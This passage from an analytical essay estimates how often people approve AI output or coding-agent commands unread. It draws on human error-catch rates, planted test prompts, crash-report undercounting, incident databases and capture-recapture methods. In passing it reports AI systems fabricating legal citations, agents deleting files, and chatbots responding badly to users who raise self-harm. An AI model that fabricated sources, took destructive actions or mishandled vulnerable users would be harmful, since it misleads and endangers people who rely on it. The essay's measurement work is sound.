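The 1.7% isn't directly comparable with the 28% for hotel reviews because it seems to include cases in which the AI was right and had no wrong answer to offer. If the AI was wrong in a tenth of the cases, the teams would have given up a right answer in 17% of those. More than one AI advised the teams, and when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the teams abandoned a right one over 10% of the time. Even so, these players resisted bad advice fairly well, perhaps because they knew the material. *Do People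 Trust AI Assistants* similarly found that advisers had more trouble arguing for a false claim when the person was already confident of the truth and could argue back.

Even when people adopt most of a model's wrong answers, its help may have little effect on their accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two best guesses on questions it was unsure about. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet their accuracy on those questions was 5.3 percentage points higher than without help, a difference small enough to be chance. The model's guesses seem to have replaced people's own mistakes more than their right answers.

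Few of these experiments involve people doing their own jobs. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. A lawyer who has read case law for 20 years may spot a fake precedent that a crowd worker would accept, though experienced lawyers failed to catch fake precedents in *Mata v. Avianca*.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good system is in practice, so the catch rates are probably higher than they would be in real use. When people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when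 the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people could tell targets from harmless items about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but wanted stronger evidence before reporting a rare one.

Suppose every item gives the searcher an impression of danger on a numerical scale. Harmless items average 0 and dangerous ones average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

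| The searcher raises the alarm above | Dangerous items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

The searcher's eyesight is the same in both rows. If ten items in 1,000 are dangerous, the lower threshold catches nine of them with about 66 false alarms, while the higher threshold catches seven with about six. Someone who has to deal with every false alarm will understandably drift towards the higher threshold.

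People can also miss things because their attention lapses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for rare and common targets, and attributed most misses of the rare ones to mind wandering. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that trained professionals miss rare targets too, with miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

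The AI was wrong half the time in the hotel-review experiment and about half the time in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If a chatbot at work is wrong once in 50 answers, its users may well catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's test, which planted only one command per session. But one dangerous command in 50 prompts is still 2%, and the share in actual use could be a tenth of that or less.

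The visual search results may not apply directly here, because reading a shell command is quite different from finding a shape in a picture. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after every item whether they were right, and they suggest that laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate it. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished.

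People may catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in experiments because the errors are rarer, or a larger share because the stakes are higher. We don't know which effect is larger, so the 13.6% could be too high or too low for programmers at work.

### From a miss rate to a base rate

A miss rate of 86.4% doesn't mean that 86.4% of approvals are mistakes. To find how often users approve something dangerous, we also need to know how often they see it:

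bad approvals per 1,000 prompts = dangerous prompts per 1,000 × miss rate

The table uses the miss rate from Anthropic's test, the rate after 50 or more prompts, and an invented 50% for more careful users. The frequencies of dangerous prompts are assumptions.

| Dangerous prompts per 1,000 | Bad approvals at a 50% miss rate | At 86.4% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
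| 10 | 5 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 38 |

The number of bad approvals depends much more on how often dangerous prompts appear than on the miss rate. It nearly doubles from the most careful users to the least careful, but increases 400-fold from the top row to the bottom. Nobody has published the frequency of dangerous prompts. The refusal rates of OpenAI's and Cursor's automated reviewers, about 1% and 4%, would match the last two rows, but they are only a rough guide.

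If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the miss rate is 86.4%, someone who answers 100 prompts a day would approve a dangerous command about once every 12 working days. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, that would happen about twice a year.

Over-delegation also includes harmless prompts that the user should have read and didn't, so to estimate its base rate we need to know how many people read the prompts, not just how many approved a bad one. The catch rate gives only the share of people who read the prompt (*r*) multiplied by the share of readers who recognise the danger (*d*). If readers recognise a dangerous command 80% of the time, a catch rate of 13.6% means that 17% of people read the prompt (0.136 ÷ 0.8) and 83% didn't. If they recognise it only 20% of the time, 68% read it and 32% didn't. The command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous, so 80% seems closer.

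To estimate the rate of over-delegation, we also need the share of prompts that warranted reading. Suppose 83% of prompts go unread, whatever they contain. If half of all prompts warranted reading, users would over-delegate on about 41% of prompts. If 5% warranted reading, they would over-delegate on about 4%. In both cases, users could be approving fewer than one dangerous command per 1,000 prompts.

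### Test prompts in real work

The miss rate in real work is also unknown, but companies could measure it by planting harmless test prompts in that work. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners spot it, they learn at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor individual screeners and send those who fall below a standard for more training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

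A coding agent could occasionally show its user a dangerous command that it would not run. If the user approved the command, the company would record a miss. With 10,000 users who each answer 100 prompts a day, one test in every 1,000 prompts would give 1,000 results a day, about as many as in Anthropic's experiment. The users would be working on their own code with their own files at risk, which would remove the main weakness of that experiment. Testing each person several times over a few months would also show whether the misses come from a careless minority.

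The tests could change the behaviour they measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a T, and told the students the answer after each, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays. Test prompts might likewise make programmers more careful, especially if they had to consent first. That would be good for safety, but the measured catch rate would be higher than among users who never get tests. Keeping the tests rare and not announcing the results would reduce this effect.

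Any safety benefit may also be limited mainly to the kinds of error that are planted. In a second experiment with two different targets, the extra displays mainly helped people find the target that appeared in them more often. Programmers who get used to fake commands that delete folders might be no better at noticing one that sends passwords to a stranger. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan.

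To estimate how many real prompts are dangerous, security experts would have to examine a random sample of them, including the scripts that the commands run. Planted prompts can't provide this estimate, because the company decides how many to plant. The sample would need to be large. Even in a sample of 3,000, finding three dangerous prompts would give an estimate of one per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Multiplying this rate by a miss rate from planted prompts would give the first estimate of bad approvals in which both numbers come from real work.

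## Biases that make over-delegation look more or less common

Until someone measures bad approvals in real work, estimates of over-delegation depend on records that omit many cases and wrongly include others. Some of the resulting biases make over-delegation look rarer than it is, others make it look more common, and some can do either.

### Too low: luck, unnoticed errors and silence

Most over-delegations cause no harm and leave no record. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviews 559 US federal court opinions in which AI played a role, and notes that near-misses rarely reach a court because a negligence claim normally requires actual harm. Fabricated citations are a partial exception, because a judge can punish them before they affect a case.

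When something does go wrong, it still has to get into a record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database of AI incidents:

- The harm is detectable.
- Someone recognises it as an AI failure.
- A record of it exists and survives.
- The record reaches someone who reports it.
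- The database picks up the report.
- The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If half of all cases passed each of the six filters, one in 64 would reach the database. The real shares are unknown and vary with the type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes.

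The search method also affects the count. Yu and Hutson searched opinions from 2006 to April 2026 and found 217 about the use of AI in legal proceedings, most of them about a party's AI-generated documents. UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal cases of AI-related sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Yu and Hutson looked for the words "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages of each opinion, which would miss an opinion that mentioned only ChatGPT.

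People who skip a check also have reasons to keep quiet about it. A lawyer who finds a fake citation in an old brief may hope that nobody else does, and a driver who was texting before a crash is unlikely to tell the police.

### Phone use that police reports miss

Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026), in *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, measured how much of drivers' cellphone use the police record. They used data from safe-driving apps, which detect crashes and log when the driver calls, touches the phone or has the screen unlocked. They matched nearly 17,000 of these crashes to police reports from four US states between 2021 and 2024, accepting a match if the two records were within 15 minutes and one mile of each other.

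The counts come from IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026).

| Crashes | Time before impact | Phone use in app data | Phone use in police reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,543 single-vehicle | 10 seconds | 65 | 9 | 7 |
| 1,543 single-vehicle | 30 seconds | 107 | 9 | 12 |
| 15,301 two-vehicle | 10 seconds | 691 | 39 | 18 |
| 15,301 two-vehicle | 30 seconds | 1,230 | 39 | 32 |

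The study's headline, that police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least seven, comes from the first row. "At least" means only that seven is the smallest of the four ratios. That row has just nine police records, so chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 4 to 15.

More than half of the 65 cases were passive use, meaning the screen was unlocked but the driver wasn't touching it. Many of these drivers were probably following a navigation app, and an officer may be right not to call that distraction. But if we count only calls and touches, the ratio in the first row is still about six (25 against 4).

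However, the app data miss phone use by drivers without the app and apps that run through the car's own screen. Cox told the television station WFTV that drivers aren't forthcoming about phone use and that officers find it very hard to prove.

Police had written a report on every one of these crashes, yet the record included at most about one in seven instances of phone use. Nobody writes a report when a programmer approves a command without reading it and nothing goes wrong, so the fraction of such cases that gets recorded is probably far lower.

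### Why Tesla files 85% of the reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires car makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule covers crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved. But car makers can report only the crashes they know about.

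According to the NTSB, Tesla filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other makers filed fewer than ten each. For 83% of Tesla's reports, the company learned of the crash through telematics, data sent by the car itself.

Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Without Ford's help, neither the investigators nor the local police could have found out whether the hands-free system had been on.

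About 74% of all reports came from telematics, which alerts the maker automatically, and Tesla filed 95% of those. Without the telematics reports, Tesla's total would fall to about 415 and all other makers' combined total to about 325, so Tesla's share would drop from 85% to 56%. The true effect of automatic reporting is probably smaller, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes in other ways.

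The remaining difference could reflect how many cars have the system, how far people drive with it on, or how safe it is. The NTSB notes that more than half of 2023 models from nine other large makers could have Level 2 systems. Ranking companies by their number of reports would therefore penalise the one that detects its crashes most reliably. The ranking would also be a poor measure of how often drivers stop watching, since attentive drivers can crash too.

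### Too high: vivid cases, failures and heavy users

News coverage over-represents dramatic events. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with articles in three news outlets. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide's share of *New York Times* coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The evidence that people's own estimates are skewed in a similar way is weaker. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues concluded that they are in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), but Pachur reanalysed their data along with two later studies in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024). The media favoured dramatic causes in all three studies, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the original.

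Pachur suggests that people judge deadly risks more from what happens to those they know than from the news. This may work less well for over-delegation, because we usually hear when an acquaintance dies, but not when a colleague sends off a report without checking it. So although stories about deleted databases are a poor guide to how common over-delegation is, people who read them don't necessarily overestimate it.

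Researchers who sample only failures will also overestimate how common over-delegation is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 coding sessions run without checks, and 5% of these fail, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. Unchecked sessions would then account for 5 of the 9.5 expected failures, or more than half, although they make up only 10% of all sessions.

IIHS's *Distracted driving* describes a study that monitored drivers continuously for a year and found that those who spent the most driving time on their phones also had the highest rates of crashes and near-crashes. The share of app users who were on their phones in the 30 seconds before a crash, 7% to 8%, therefore probably overstates phone use in ordinary driving. Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions has the same weakness, because it leaves out the sessions that no safety system flagged.

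Heavy users can also make a habit look more widespread than it is. If ten people each run 50 sessions in bypass mode while 90 others each run five sessions with prompts, bypass mode accounts for 53% of sessions but only 10% of people. The 53% is the right figure for how much work goes unsupervised, but it would be wrong to report it as "half of programmers". Companies could avoid this by publishing both the share of sessions and the share of users.

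False alarms also push estimates up, especially when the behaviour is rare. For example, some ready-made citation checkers wrongly flag many genuine references for every fabricated one.

### Either way: volunteers, sponsors and attention

Data from volunteers can be biased in either direction. According to IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show*, safe-driving apps promise savings to people who enrol and let insurers set premiums by how they drive. People who text while driving have less reason to enrol, and those who enrol have a reason to drive more carefully, so the apps probably record less phone use than is typical. By contrast, programmers who agree to publish their sessions with a coding agent may be unusually keen on AI, which could make unsupervised work look more common than it is.

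Researchers can look for this bias by comparing volunteers with people who never signed up. IIHS's *New ways to measure driver cellphone use could yield better data* describes one such comparison, between app data and NHTSA's roadside observations of drivers using devices. A company that makes a coding agent could check whether the approval rate in accounts that share their data differs from the overall rate.

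Sponsors can push figures up or down, depending on what they sell, by choosing which of several accurate figures to publish. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which supplied the phone data for the police study, leaves passive use out of its own studies of distraction. Including passive use raises the count for the ten seconds before single-vehicle crashes from 25 to 65.

Over-delegation can seem to become more common just because people look harder for it. If the share of cases they find rises from 5% to 10%, the number of known cases doubles even if nobody behaves differently. This could easily happen to Charlotin's database of court decisions, which relies partly on volunteers. It would also happen to crash reports if NHTSA followed the NTSB's recommendation to require new Level 2 cars to report crashes to their manufacturers automatically.

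Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which the number of known cases rose while the underlying rate probably fell. They looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries from 2024 and 12 from 2025.

They then estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published rates and the number of chatbot users.

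| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The estimates depend on the assumption that OpenAI's rates apply to other companies' chatbots. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of bad responses fell. Even so, a sixfold increase in entries is poor evidence that chatbots became six times as dangerous. The same caution applies to reports of AI agents deleting files, since both the number of agents and the interest in their mistakes have grown.

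### Dividing by the ascertainment fraction

If we know what share of real events a record captures, we can estimate how many there were:

real events = recorded events ÷ ascertainment fraction

Suppose police in one county record phone use in 20 crashes. Dividing 20 by the fraction for the ten seconds before single-vehicle crashes (9 ÷ 65, or 14%) gives an estimate of about 144 crashes. Dividing it by the fraction for the 30 seconds before two-vehicle crashes (39 ÷ 1,230, or 3.2%) gives about 631. Both fractions come from the same study, so the choice of fraction can matter more than the count.

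The fraction also has to cover every step between the behaviour and the record. Publishers had acted on only 1.6% of the biomedical papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references, so dividing the number of papers publishers acted on by 0.016 gives the number of papers with fabrications that the audit found. To include papers whose authors pasted in references unchecked but happened to get no fabrications, we would also have to divide by the chance that an unchecked reference list contains one.

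For most kinds of over-delegation, nobody has measured what share of cases gets recorded. Dividing the number of known cases by an assumed share is still useful for testing claims. Anyone who says that five known cases prove the problem is rare must believe that a large share of cases gets recorded, and would need to justify that belief.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

Two figures describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

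flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In İlter's corrected audit of survey papers, an automatic first pass flagged 49 of 9,012 references as possible fabrications. After manual review, İlter judged 13 references to be fabricated, only five of which were among the 49.

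| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 49 ÷ 9,012 | 0.544% |
| Sensitivity | 5 ÷ 13 | 38.5% |
| Specificity | 1 − 44 ÷ 8,999 | 99.511% |
| True rate | (0.00544 + 0.99511 − 1) ÷ (0.385 + 0.99511 − 1) | 0.144% |

The formula necessarily returns the rate that İlter found by hand, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same references. In practice, researchers would measure both on a small sample and apply them to a much larger collection.

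This is very hard to do well for rare events, because a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity were about 0.05 percentage points lower, at 99.456%, the estimate would be zero, and if it were 0.05 points higher, the estimate would nearly double, to 0.28%. That difference is only about five false alarms in 9,000 references. To measure specificity that precisely with 95% confidence, researchers would have to check about 75,000 genuine references.

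Sensitivity is also uncertain because it is estimated from only 13 fabrications. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 64%, and that uncertainty alone would put the true rate anywhere from 0.09% to 0.32%. When fabrications are this rare, checking every flagged reference by hand is better than relying on the formula. Someone also has to check a sample of the unflagged references, since İlter's first pass missed eight of the 13 fabrications.

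The formula works much better for common behaviour, such as AI-written complaints or distracted driving, than for rare behaviour, such as fabricated references. If 30% of references were fabricated and the same detector checked them, assuming a specificity 0.05 percentage points lower would change the estimate only from 30% to 29.9%.

Cohen-Sasson reached the figure of 13.9% for freely written court complaints by subtracting a baseline, which removes false alarms but doesn't add the AI-written complaints that the test missed. If the test flagged 60% of AI-written complaints and 10% of others, the true share of AI-written complaints would be 28% (13.9 ÷ 0.5).

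### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists can show how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose list A has 60 cases, list B has 40, and 12 appear on both. List A then contains 30% of the cases on list B (12 ÷ 40). If it also contains 30% of all cases, there must be 200 in total (60 ÷ 0.3). In general,

total = cases on A × cases on B ÷ cases on both.

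The two lists contain 88 distinct cases, so an estimated 112 are on neither. Chapman's formula, a common adjustment for small numbers, gives a slightly lower total of about 191 (61 × 41 ÷ 13 − 1).

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Two lists that both draw on publicized cases violate it. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, of which 100 were in the news. Each list independently includes half of the cases in the news and 1% of the other 900.

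| | In the news | Not in the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| On list B | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| On both lists | 25 | about 0 | 25 |

The formula gives 59 × 59 ÷ 25, or about 139 cases, when there are really 1,000. Both lists draw on the news, so they share many cases, which makes them look more complete than they are. In effect, the formula estimates how many cases made the news.

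The two best-known public lists of AI incidents would miss an over-delegation that never made the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news articles automatically, and volunteers submit mostly news articles to the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues report that the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database had 1,460, and that their sources probably overlap substantially. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of companies' risk disclosures, notes that such databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

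Matching errors can have the opposite effect. In the police study, the app data showed phone use in the 30 seconds before 1,337 crashes and police recorded it in 48, but both sources recorded the same activity in only three. The formula would give a total of 21,392 crashes with phone use, more than the nearly 17,000 crashes in the study. Both sources sometimes recorded phone use but listed different activities, and counting those cases as non-matches makes the overlap far too small. Some pairs of records may also describe different crashes.

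Where the lists are better, the correction can change a comparison between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examined cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among military personnel from the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 for those who had deployed and from 0.38 to 0.44 for the others, so the deployed group's excess risk rose from 50% to 73%. Estimates of the number of cases in the deployed group ranged from 40 to 53 across six statistical models. Correction could also change a comparison between lawyers and pro se litigants if courts miss more fake citations from one group than from the other.

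We can't tell from a capture-recapture estimate whether the lists it used were suitable. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on records of AI agents' actions for which the true total was known. It worked well under some conditions, but under others the estimate was badly wrong and nothing in the output showed it. This happened, for example, when some kinds of action were more likely to be missing than others.

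The most useful second list would come from a random sample. If a librarian checked 1,000 randomly chosen AI-assisted filings and found 40 with fake citations, two of which were already in Charlotin's database, the database's ascertainment fraction would be about 5%. Publicity could not inflate the overlap, because a filing's chance of being sampled would not depend on whether anyone had noticed it. With only two matches, though, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 17%.

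### Which biases can be corrected

The directions in the table refer to the base rate of over-delegation unless it names another quantity.

| Evidence | Main biases | Likely direction | Is there a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and incident databases | Lucky and unnoticed cases missing; vivid cases favoured; changing attention | Total too low; severity too high; trend unclear | Two lists, but only if they don't share the same publicity |
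| Court records | Correct but unchecked filings missing; unnoticed fakes; volunteers' search effort | Too low | Division, once someone measures the fraction with a random sample |
| Full audits of papers | Correct but unchecked references missing; false alarms and missed fabrications | Unchecked references too low; fabrications either way | Hand checks or the detector formula for fabrications; none yet for correct references |
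| Product logs | Heavy users; sponsors' choice of figures; no record of reading, later review or stakes | Either way | Partly: count users as well as sessions |
| Driver monitoring | Volunteers who know about the camera; sensors that miss phone use; choice of road | Often too low, but false alarms can make it too high | Partly: video checks of the sensors and comparison with non-volunteers |
| Surveys | Reluctance to admit carelessness; questions that ask "ever" or "always" | Answers too low; headlines often too high | Possible, by logging the same people's behaviour |
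| Planted-error tests | Low stakes; awareness of being tested; errors more common than in real work | Miss rate either way | Partly: harmless test prompts in real work |
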